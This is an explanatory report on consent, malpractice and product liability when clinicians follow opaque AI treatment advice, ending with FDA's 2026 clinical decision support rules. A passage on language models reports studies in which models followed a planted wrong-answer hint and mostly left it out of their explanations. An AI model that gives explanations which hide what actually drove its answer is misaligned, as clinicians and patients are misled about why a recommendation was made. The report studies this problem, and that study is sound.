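# Consent and liability when clinicians follow AI treatment advice that no one can explain

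## The situation and the legal ideas needed to follow it

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient. Much of it now learns patterns from large numbers of patient records instead of applying rules written by experts. Often no one can trace a recommendation back to reasons that a clinician could check. A system with this problem is called an unexplainable AI, or black box.

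When a doctor follows advice from an AI system that no one can explain and the patient is harmed, courts have to apply rules that judges and legislators made for human advisers and ordinary products. Those rules determine what the patient should have been told before agreeing to treatment, whether the doctor was careless, whether the software company owes compensation, and how an injured person could prove a fault that nobody can see. In the United States, these questions belong mostly to tort law, the law of civil wrongs. As the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains, tort law is largely a matter for the states, and judges developed much of it case by case, so there is no single American answer. England and the European Union answer some of these questions differently.

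### A prostate cancer case

*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) begins with a hypothetical patient who has prostate cancer. This report assumes that the cancer has not spread beyond the prostate. He could have his prostate removed (radical prostatectomy) or choose active surveillance, which means regular tests and no treatment unless the cancer advances. His doctor recommends surgery. She explains at length the operation, its benefits and its risks, which include erectile dysfunction and incontinence. She does not tell him that her recommendation came from an AI system that analysed his age, tumour size and other details in his electronic health record.

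Cohen gives no accuracy figures for the system, so these are invented. Of every 100 men like this one, the system picks the better option for 90, and doctors working alone pick it for 85. Nobody can tell in advance which ten men the system gets wrong. This man is one of them, and surveillance would have served him better, but he has the surgery, which leaves him incontinent and impotent.

The case is hard because following the system injured this man, yet a doctor who cannot see its reasons, and has no other clue to its mistakes, does best on average by following it. There are only two options, so whenever the doctor and the system disagree, one of them is right. If the system's ten errors all fall among the doctors' fifteen, the two disagree about five men, and the system is right about all five. If their errors never coincide, they disagree about 25 men, and the system is right about 15.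 The system is therefore right in at least 60% of disagreements.

His injuries are realistic. *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments* (Lane, Donovan and colleagues, 2022) reports on 2,565 men in ProtecT, a British trial. Six years after surgery, 85% reported erectile dysfunction and 20% still needed at least one incontinence pad a day. Among men who stayed on monitoring, erectile dysfunction rose from 35% to 53% over the same period, and pad use did not change.

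Surgery does make the cancer less likely to spread. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, by Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, reported on the 1,643 ProtecT patients who agreed to have their treatment chosen at random. According to the review *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, the cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitoring group and 4.7% of the surgery group. Deaths from it were 3.1% and 2.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial began before doctors used MRI scans to sort patients by risk, so its results apply only loosely to a low-risk man today. Still, a sensible doctor could recommend monitoring or surgery, so a wrong recommendation from the software would look reasonable.

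### How many doctors take advice from AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reported that 81% use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The underlying report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), supports a lower figure. It found that 72% of physicians had brought at least one AI tool into their practice, and another 9% did not know which tools their practice offered. The rise from 38% to 72% is the fairer comparison, but it is imperfect because the AMA changed its list of uses and its answer options between surveys.

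Much of this use is paperwork. In the 2026 survey, 30% of physicians used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes, 28% to summarise charts, 19% to draft replies to patients and 18% to translate. Some used it for tasks closer to medical judgement, with 39% using it to summarise research and standards of care and 17% to help with diagnosis.

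The AMA published no separate figure for treatment recommendations, so its survey doesn't show how many doctors are in the same position as the one in the prostate case. The 39% probably includes some of them, since a doctor who asks for the standard of care for a localised tumour is getting treatment advice. OpenEvidence, whose tool answers doctors' medical questions, estimates that 40% of US doctors use the tool every day. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) repeats this estimate without a check from outside the company.

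Doctors worry about liability. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, they put clear liability rules first and new requirements to tell patients about AI last.

### Who can be sued, and for what

The case has four parties: the patient, the clinician, the hospital that put the AI system into use (the deployer) and the company that built it (the developer). The system cannot be a defendant. Schweikart (2021) notes in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?* that courts have not treated machines as legal persons.

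The man has two possible claims against the doctor. He can allege malpractice, meaning that she treated him carelessly. He can also allege that she failed to obtain his informed consent because she left out material information, meaning anything a reasonable patient would consider significant in deciding about treatment. The consent claim does not require the recommendation to have been bad, but on Cohen's reading of US law it would usually fail if her use of AI was the only thing she didn't disclose.

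The man would normally rely on vicarious liability to sue the hospital. Under this rule, an employer is liable for the negligence of its employees at work. He would not have to show that the hospital itself did anything wrong, but he would first have to show that its doctor was negligent. Schweikart doubts that the rule could make a hospital liable for its software as if the software were an employee, because the rule is based on the employer's control over the employee, and a hospital has less control over a system the more autonomously it works.

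The claim against the developer is for product liability, which depends on whether the software was defective. The doctor's conduct can still matter, because under the US learned intermediary doctrine the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the clinician.

### The four elements of negligence

A malpractice claim is a negligence claim against a professional. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed him a duty and breached it, that he suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. If he fails to prove any one of these four elements, he recovers nothing.

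The man can easily establish duty. A doctor owes her patient the standard of care, which is the level of care the law expects of a competent clinician in the same circumstances.

Breach is much harder. Courts ask what a reasonable physician with the same training would have done, and they have traditionally deferred to the profession's usual practice, but there may be none for a new technology. Schweikart adds that if nobody knows the reasoning behind a black box's recommendation, it may be impossible to say whether that reasoning was sound. The doctor can argue that she followed a system with a better record than her own, and the patient can answer that she failed to use her own judgement, which is what he came to her for.

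Causation has two parts. The first is the but-for test, under which the court considers whether the injury would have happened anyway. Suppose a court decides that the doctor should have made up her own mind. Doctors working alone would still have chosen wrongly for 15 of the 100 men. This man may be one of them, and if so, he would have had the operation anyway. The same test applies to the injury itself. In ProtecT, over half of the monitored men had erectile dysfunction at six years, so the defence can argue that he might have developed it with age. His incontinence is easier to attribute to the surgery.

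The other part, proximate cause, limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Schweikart, citing the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, raises the concern that a black box may do things that neither its creator nor its user could foresee. That concern seems weaker in the prostate case. Nobody could have predicted this particular error, but if a system is wrong for ten men in 100, some of them will have needless surgery, and its side effects are well known.

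The remaining element, damage, is clear. He can claim compensation for his costs and for his pain and suffering, subject to any legal limit on such awards.

Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court may infer negligence from an accident of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without it, even if the claimant cannot show exactly what went wrong. The doctrine would probably not help this man, even though no one can explain the AI's advice, because careful doctors also choose the wrong treatment for some patients. Schweikart adds that courts look for a defendant who had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, while an AI system may have many developers as well as a hospital and a doctor using it.

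### How product liability differs

Product liability is a form of strict liability, which means that a seller can be liable however careful it was. One justification is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can. According to the Congressional Research Service, a claimant must usually show that the defendant commercially sells such products and sold this one, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the claimant's injury. The defect may be in the manufacture, the design (a design defect) or the warnings (a failure to warn).

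For the man with prostate cancer, this removes the argument over what a reasonable programmer would have done. He must instead prove a defect, and a single wrong recommendation is not enough. The developer will say that its system outperforms doctors and that every diagnostic tool has an error rate. To answer, he needs to identify a specific flaw. One possible flaw, which Schweikart describes as common, is that the system was trained on data that do not represent the patients it is used on. If it was trained on data from men unlike him, he has the beginnings of a case. But he has to find that out first, and Schweikart thinks opacity may sometimes make a defect impossible to establish. It may also be unclear which of several firms counts as the manufacturer, and lawyers disagree about whether such software is a medical device for this purpose.

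### Three sources of opacity

How much a claimant can find out depends on why the system is opaque. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, quoted by Cohen, explains that a system may follow explicit rules too complicated for anyone to grasp, such as a rule that patients in a certain region of a many-dimensional space have a higher risk of stroke. In other systems nobody, including the programmers, knows exactly which factors produced the result. Schweikart's example is Deep Patient, which learned from the records of about 700,000 people and became very good at predicting diseases, including liver cancer. A clinician who had used it admitted not knowing how it worked. A doctor can at least give reasons that a colleague can compare with the patient's record, although, as some writers point out, human experts cannot fully explain their judgements either.

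With trade secrecy, by contrast, the developer may know how its product reaches a recommendation but decline to say. Price reserves the term "black box" for systems that their developers cannot explain, though to the doctor at the bedside both kinds look the same. The difference matters in court, because a judge can order a company to disclose a secret but not an explanation that nobody has. Even full disclosure may not help a claimant much without an expert, since, as *How the machine thinks* points out, technical illiteracy is also a form of opacity.

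Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are the newest source of opacity. They readily explain their answers in fluent prose, but these post-hoc explanations, meaning explanations given after the fact, may not match the computation that produced the answer. The problem also occurs outside medicine. According to the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a question could influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

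*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same thing in three commercial models, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model listed its reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out those words, one step at a time, and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reported a similar test on six models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed the answer in 23.3% of cases.

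These deletion tests probably overstate the problem, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis. If any one of them is enough, deleting another doesn't change the answer, even if the model had used it. Afolabi and colleagues avoided this weakness in another experiment by adding a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct one. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini Pro 2.5 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

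A medical record is unlikely to contain anything as crude as a line that gives away the answer, but a referral letter might well say that the patient is "for surgery". A model that took its recommendation from those words could write a persuasive paragraph about the patient's age and tumour size instead. The doctor would have no reason to doubt it, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites evidence that specific explanations make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

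## Whether a doctor needs an explanation to use a recommendation well

If the doctor in the prostate case could see the system's reasons, she might be able to tell whether its advice is wrong for this patient. Some writers think she needs those reasons before she can responsibly act on the advice, while others think a good record in testing is enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question and found no consensus, and no trend over time towards either view.

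### What a doctor loses without reasons

Suppose a doctor leaned towards surveillance before an AI system recommended surgery. If a colleague had disagreed with her, she could have asked him why, and his answer might have shown that he had misread the biopsy or noticed something she had missed. The system gives no reasons that she can check against the patient's record, so she must either drop her own view or reject advice from a source with a better track record than hers.

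An AI system's mistakes may also lack the usual warning signs. A consultant surgeon interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that a junior doctor's error usually shows, for instance in a question left out of the history or a hesitant voice, but an AI system can be wrong and sound certain. Seventeen of the 22 professionals in that study raised this worry.

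An explanation can also help a doctor notice a flaw that accuracy figures don't show. In an often-cited example, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to become severely ill. Those patients did do better, but only because hospitals treated them so aggressively. Using the score to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. A doctor who could see that asthma had lowered the score would have spotted the problem.

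The other worry is that a doctor may be unable to justify her decision afterwards, though she has more to say in her defence than one writer quoted by Blackman and Veerapen suggests. The writer imagines the trial of a doctor who followed a black box. She says the advice seemed reasonable, the patient says his injury proves it wasn't, and she has no reasoning to offer in reply. If she had overridden the system, she would have had to defend her choice without knowing what she was disagreeing with. But a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision, as Blackman and Veerapen point out, and she can still describe her examination of the patient, the system's record and the ordinary medical case for surgery.

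### Drugs, scanners and guidelines

People who think accuracy is enough say that medicine has always worked this way. Blackman and Veerapen identify Alex John London as the leading figure on this side. London argued in 2019 that doctors understand the causes of disease so poorly that the results of careful testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. For years surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic breast surgery because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. That explanation made a harmful practice look sensible until clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong.

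Other writers in the review point to paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants, which doctors prescribe although nobody fully understands how they work. Doctors also rely on MRI scans without being able to explain how the scanner works.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because an AI treatment recommendation replaces part of the doctor's own choice. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it steadies a patient's mood, but she knows why she chose it for this patient and what would have changed her mind. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor using AI can compare her patient with the people whose data trained the system, much as she would compare him with the participants in a drug trial. That is a fair answer if the developer has published a description of the data.

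Drugs are also more stable than AI models. A tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, and although patients respond differently, doctors can often apply the results of a trial to their own practice. A model's accuracy depends on the data people give it. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images because the lighting was poor. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI ultrasound tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few for a reliable range, but because every operator scanned the same patients, the operators must account for much of the variation.

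A model can also learn patterns peculiar to the institutions that supplied its data. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* cites work by Zech and colleagues, who used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and found that a pneumonia model performed well partly because of misleading correlations. When a developer updates its software, the old test results are for a version the hospital no longer uses.

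Drugs and medical AI also differ in how thoroughly they are tested. Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept the drug comparison in their 2021 article *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, they say, and reasonably trust it because regulators approved it and other experts scrutinise it. But they also report that most medical AI devices had by then entered the US market after their makers showed that they were equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. The comparison therefore supports relying on AI only if it has been tested as thoroughly as a drug, and much of it has not.

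Blackman and Veerapen reject the scanner comparison because the radiologists who read MRI scans understand the physics. They prefer to compare AI with clinical practice guidelines, where about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors weigh those recommendations against everything else they know, and could treat AI advice the same way. This seems the best of the three comparisons, since a guideline, like the AI, tells the doctor what to do. One difference is that the doctor can read a guideline and see which patients it covers.

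They also argue that a doctor doesn't need an explanation, whether or not she has other information about the right treatment. If she does, she can combine it with the black box's advice and give the patient her own reasons. If she doesn't, she couldn't judge an explanation anyway. This leaves out the doctor who can't work out the right answer alone but can recognise a bad reason. If she learned that the words "for surgery" in a referral letter had produced the recommendation, she would know to discount it, even if she was unsure about the tumour.

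### How software explains a black box

For that to work, the explanation has to be true. Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system that people often confuse. An interpretable model uses a formula or a set of rules simple enough for a person to follow, so the calculation itself is the explanation. Explainable AI, as the industry uses the term, usually keeps the black box and adds a second, simpler model to supply a post-hoc explanation. Developers fit this second model to the black box's outputs, not to patient outcomes.

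One common method measures how much each input changed the output. Suppose the prostate system uses only age and tumour size, gives surgery a score out of 100, and recommends it above 50. The software starts with an average patient and enters this man's details in different combinations. The scores here are invented.

| Details entered | Score for surgery |
|---|---|
| None (average patient) | 40 |
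| His age only | 50 |
| His tumour size only | 60 |
| Both | 80 |

His age adds 10 points if it goes in first and 20 if it goes in second, an average of 15. His tumour size adds 20 if it goes in first and 30 if it goes in second, an average of 25. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the 40 points that separate him from the average patient. The doctor's screen would show "tumour size +25, age +15".

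Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so the software tries a sample and fits a simpler formula to the results. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model that recommends insulin doses. It also scores pairs of inputs, because the effect of one factor in diabetes often depends on another.

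Even a perfect set of scores would not show the doctor why the system gives tumour size so much weight, or whether it should. The scores are also usually imperfect. Babic and colleagues observe that a simple model that matched the black box exactly would be no different from it. They call the result "ersatz understanding" because the doctor feels she understands the system better when she may not. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a quite different explanation of the same diagnosis.

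*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients. It recommended rigorously testing the model and advised against requiring explanations.

Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model's output, have the same trouble. A 2022 study tested seven heat-map methods on X-rays showing ten conditions. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, the maps located disease less well than radiologists did. When a map highlights the wrong area, the doctor can't tell whether the map is inaccurate or the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

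He and colleagues tried to improve their explanations by having three specialists review them. In one case a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down and his blood glucose had gone up, yet the explanation showed this combination as a reason to lower the next dose. The researchers added constraints that made the explanations agree with medical knowledge, and the combination then appeared as a reason to raise the dose. The share of items that experts rated fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the experts were judging whether the reasons made medical sense, and the constraints changed the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model did treat that combination as a reason to lower the dose, the revised explanation would hide the error.

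Some doctors distrust simplified explanations of AI models. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians unanimously objected to a design that summarized a ventilator model as a set of rules. Two of them wrote that it gave "false security".

A hospital could avoid the problem by choosing an interpretable model from the start. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends this option. Blackman and Veerapen object that the best interpretable model can at most equal the best model overall, since interpretable models are a subset of all possible models. That is true of the best models anyone could build, but a hospital chooses among models that exist, and it needs the one that works best with its doctors. Any loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Babic and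 colleagues expect a loss in reading images or genetic sequences, but not necessarily in predictions from a few well-defined facts in a medical record. A system that relies on age and tumour size may fall into the second group.

Language models' written explanations often leave out what produced the answer, and they may also leave out the influence of the doctor's own opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models on 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. With that reasoning, the share of simulations in which model and clinician agreed on at least three next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. If a doctor types in her own plan and the model agrees, its agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the plan than she might think.

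### Whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate. Experiments can test this only if some of the AI's advice is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. Yet Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues (2025), in *Translating AI to the Bedside with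 Physician Buy-In*, found 18 surveys in which most respondents said that physicians who disagreed with an AI system would trust their own judgement or ask a senior colleague.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect against this. Each clinician made diagnoses for nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Accurate predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss, even though they made the models' flaws visible. The University of Michigan's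 *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model whose explanation highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

Later studies have mostly found small benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

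He and colleagues tested their insulin explanations on eight clinicians and 40 cases, measuring error against doses set by an expert panel. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. Again the gain from adding the explanation was not significant, and practice may account for some of it because all the clinicians went through the conditions in the same order. Their average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. In ten further cases the researchers secretly scrambled the explanations. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors were the most vulnerable.

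The results are mixed across the research as a whole. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another 2026 review, found 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

Part of the disagreement comes from study design. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, so anything that made the advice more persuasive would have improved their scores. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 members of the public judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by leading people to follow the advice more often, not by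 helping them spot bad advice. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that gave clinicians both right and wrong recommendations and found that explanations improved their performance overall.

Citations are a more promising kind of support, because a doctor can check them without knowing how the model works. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

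The sources were a useful guide to whether the model was right. It was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But the sources also made its mistakes more convincing. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. These samples are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions where a source seemed to support a wrong answer may have been harder.

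Overall, physicians switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only the model was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of those where only they were right. The prostate case gives a rough idea of what these rates could mean for patients. If the doctor and the system are never wrong about the same man, both are right about 75 men in 100, only the system is right about 15, and only the doctor about 10. At those rates she would make the right choice for about 91 men, compared with 90 if she always followed the system. If she is also wrong about every man the system gets wrong, she would make the right choice for only about 88. Dermatology questions differ greatly from prostate surgery, so the exact figures mean little, but looking at the evidence and deciding for herself could leave her patients slightly worse off than always following the system.

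Asking doctors which explanations they find useful isn't enough. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues in which doctors' ratings of usefulness did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them.

### What a doctor can know without an explanation

The doctor can still learn a good deal about the system. She should first look for external validation, meaning tests on patients from places that did not supply the training data. She also needs to know which decision the researchers tested. London responds to the asthma example by arguing that the model correctly predicted who would die under normal hospital care, which is different from predicting who needs that care.

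An overall error rate helps, but in the prostate case it counts an unnecessary operation the same as a dangerous cancer left untreated, even though the harms differ. The rate may also vary between groups. Suppose one patient in ten is over 75, and the system is right for 70% of these men and 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then about 90%. A doctor who is right for 85% of men at every age should usually follow the system for a man of 60 and trust her own judgment for a man of 80. She could defend either decision without knowing how the system works.

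A doctor also knows when to be careful if the developer or the hospital has recorded that the tool does badly with poor images or with a certain type of patient. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and run the tool again, so that she could see whether a slightly smaller tumour would have changed the advice. To find out how the tool affects its doctors, a hospital can record each doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends.

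Many doctors would need help to use this information. Hwang and colleagues estimate that only 19.6% of physicians and trainees know a lot about AI, although results vary widely across the underlying studies, which mostly rely on self-ratings. Doctors also can't count on experience to reveal a bad tool. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system labelled some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment, but the label was meaningless. Physicians saw labelled and unlabelled patients recover at the same rate, yet most still gave the treatment more often to labelled patients and judged it more effective for them. Most did the same in a second experiment, where the treatment didn't work for anyone.

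## What regulators require the software to show the clinician

Much of what a doctor can learn about a system without seeing its reasons has to come from the developer. In the United States, one of the main federal rules pushing developers to publish this information is the one that determines which software counts as a medical device and is therefore regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Developers often prefer to avoid device status, because they may need FDA clearance or approval before they can sell a device. Device status can also affect a patient's lawsuit, since federal approval sometimes overrides state-law claims (preemption).

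### The four criteria in the Cures Act

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA explains how it reads this part of the Act in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
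2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

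The first two criteria concern the software's input data. A radiologist's written report and a single blood glucose result are both medical information. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, and software that analyzes a radiology scan itself is a device.

The third criterion covers only software for professionals. If the man with prostate cancer had consulted the system himself, it would have counted as a device no matter how well it explained its advice.

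The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends, so software does not become a device just because some doctors follow it without thinking. Developers still need some evidence of that intent. At FDA's public briefing in March 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency may ask for usability tests if it doubts that doctors can review the basis for the software's advice.

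A developer can ask FDA whether its product is a device, but FDA treats this as optional, so in practice many developers judge their own products. As a safeguard, the Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services return a type of software to FDA's control, after public notice and comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

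FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, then reissued the new version on 29 January after correcting two pages that still reflected the old approach to urgent decisions. The guidance does not bind developers or the agency. The four criteria themselves have not changed.

The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. FDA thinks a program that names one treatment directs the doctor instead of supporting her, so it fails the third criterion. Under the 2022 version, exempt software could offer only a list of treatments, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A graphic FDA published to explain that version also classified software that produces risk scores as a device.

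Software that gives one answer still fails the third criterion, but FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. One of FDA's examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the same program also analysed laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, FDA would regulate it. The law firm note *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

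FDA also now considers urgent decisions under the fourth criterion instead of the third, reasoning that a doctor with no time to review the basis for a recommendation is more prone to automation bias. This matters because enforcement discretion excuses only a failure of the third criterion. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can qualify for that discretion, but FDA's guidance excludes one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA added in March that not every warning about the next 24 hours fails, but it did not say how to tell which ones do. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed.

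To satisfy the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the doctor:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about each patient, why that information is relevant and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
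- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

The description of the data should be detailed enough for a doctor to judge whether the patients in it resemble her own. The results should identify any groups the developer did not test and show where accuracy varied widely. The FDA expects an adequate description even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret.

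Developers had complained about the 2022 version of this advice. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls that version's disclosure requirements "virtually impossible to meet", partly because developers could not tell how much they had to reveal about proprietary methods. FDA says the 2026 recommendations are not fundamentally different, though developers should now put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the doctor.

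### The prostate system under the test

The prostate system uses the patient's age, tumour size and other details from his health record. It can meet the first criterion if the tumour size comes from a radiologist's report. If the system itself measures the tumour on an MRI scan or analyses images of the biopsy, it is a device.

His blood tests are a little harder to classify. Men on surveillance have repeated tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that can rise when cancer grows. FDA treats repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, but generally not separate measurements taken at individual appointments. A PSA test every six months seems closer to a series of separate measurements.

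The other details in the record could make the second criterion harder to meet. FDA accepts a fact about a patient as medical information only if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care. Age and tumour size qualify easily. But developers use machine learning partly because it finds patterns that nobody has described before. If the system gives weight to how often a patient has missed appointments, the developer may have no accepted source to support its relevance, and the system could fail the criterion.

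The system also recommends only one option, surgery, which FDA would treat as a specific directive. FDA's enforcement discretion should not cover this, because surgery and surveillance are both reasonable for many men with localised cancer. Yet FDA would apply that discretion to software in an example that looks similar. The software assigns each patient with chronic back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative care or referral to a surgical spine specialist. Perhaps FDA means that only one pathway is appropriate for each patient once the software has processed that patient's details. The developer of the prostate system could make the same argument, but a recommendation for surgery goes further than a referral, which leaves the surgeon to decide whether to operate.

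The developer could probably avoid this argument with a small change to the screen. FDA accepts a prioritised list of treatments, so the system could put surgery first and surveillance second. A doctor would learn little more from the list than from the single recommendation, but it would at least remind her of the other option.

The fourth criterion remains. Urgency is not a problem here because a man with localised prostate cancer usually has time to decide. The table shows how I expect different versions of the system to do.

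| Version of the prostate system | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Reads MRI scans or biopsy images itself | Device |
| Advises the patient directly | Device |
| Ranks surgery and surveillance, and shows the doctor what drove the ranking for this man | Exempt |
| Recommends only surgery, and shows what drove the recommendation | Device, but FDA won't enforce the rules if surgery is the only appropriate option |
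| Ranks both options, but shows only its data sources and test results | Probably a device |

### Whether data sources and test results are a "basis"

The last row is the hardest to satisfy, because data sources and test results may be all that the developer of a black box can truthfully provide. FDA clearly thinks machine learning can qualify for the exemption, since it lists AI among the methods a developer might describe. It has also said that large language models can qualify if they let the doctor review the basis for their recommendations.

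The closest example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, which the developer trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Doctors get a summary of its performance and have enough time to consider its advice. FDA still calls it a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record, doesn't give enough detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her patients, and doesn't tell her which key variables influenced the recommendation. FDA considers these failings together, so the example doesn't settle whether failing to disclose the key variables would have been enough alone to make the software a device.

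The comparison with drugs would not help a developer much. FDA accepts software that ranks chemotherapy drugs by their results in clinical studies, if it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match her patient. Those studies compare treatments, so the doctor can read them and see why one drug ranked above another. A validation study of the prostate system would only show how often the system is right. That would give the doctor a reason to trust the software, but it would not explain why this man should have surgery.

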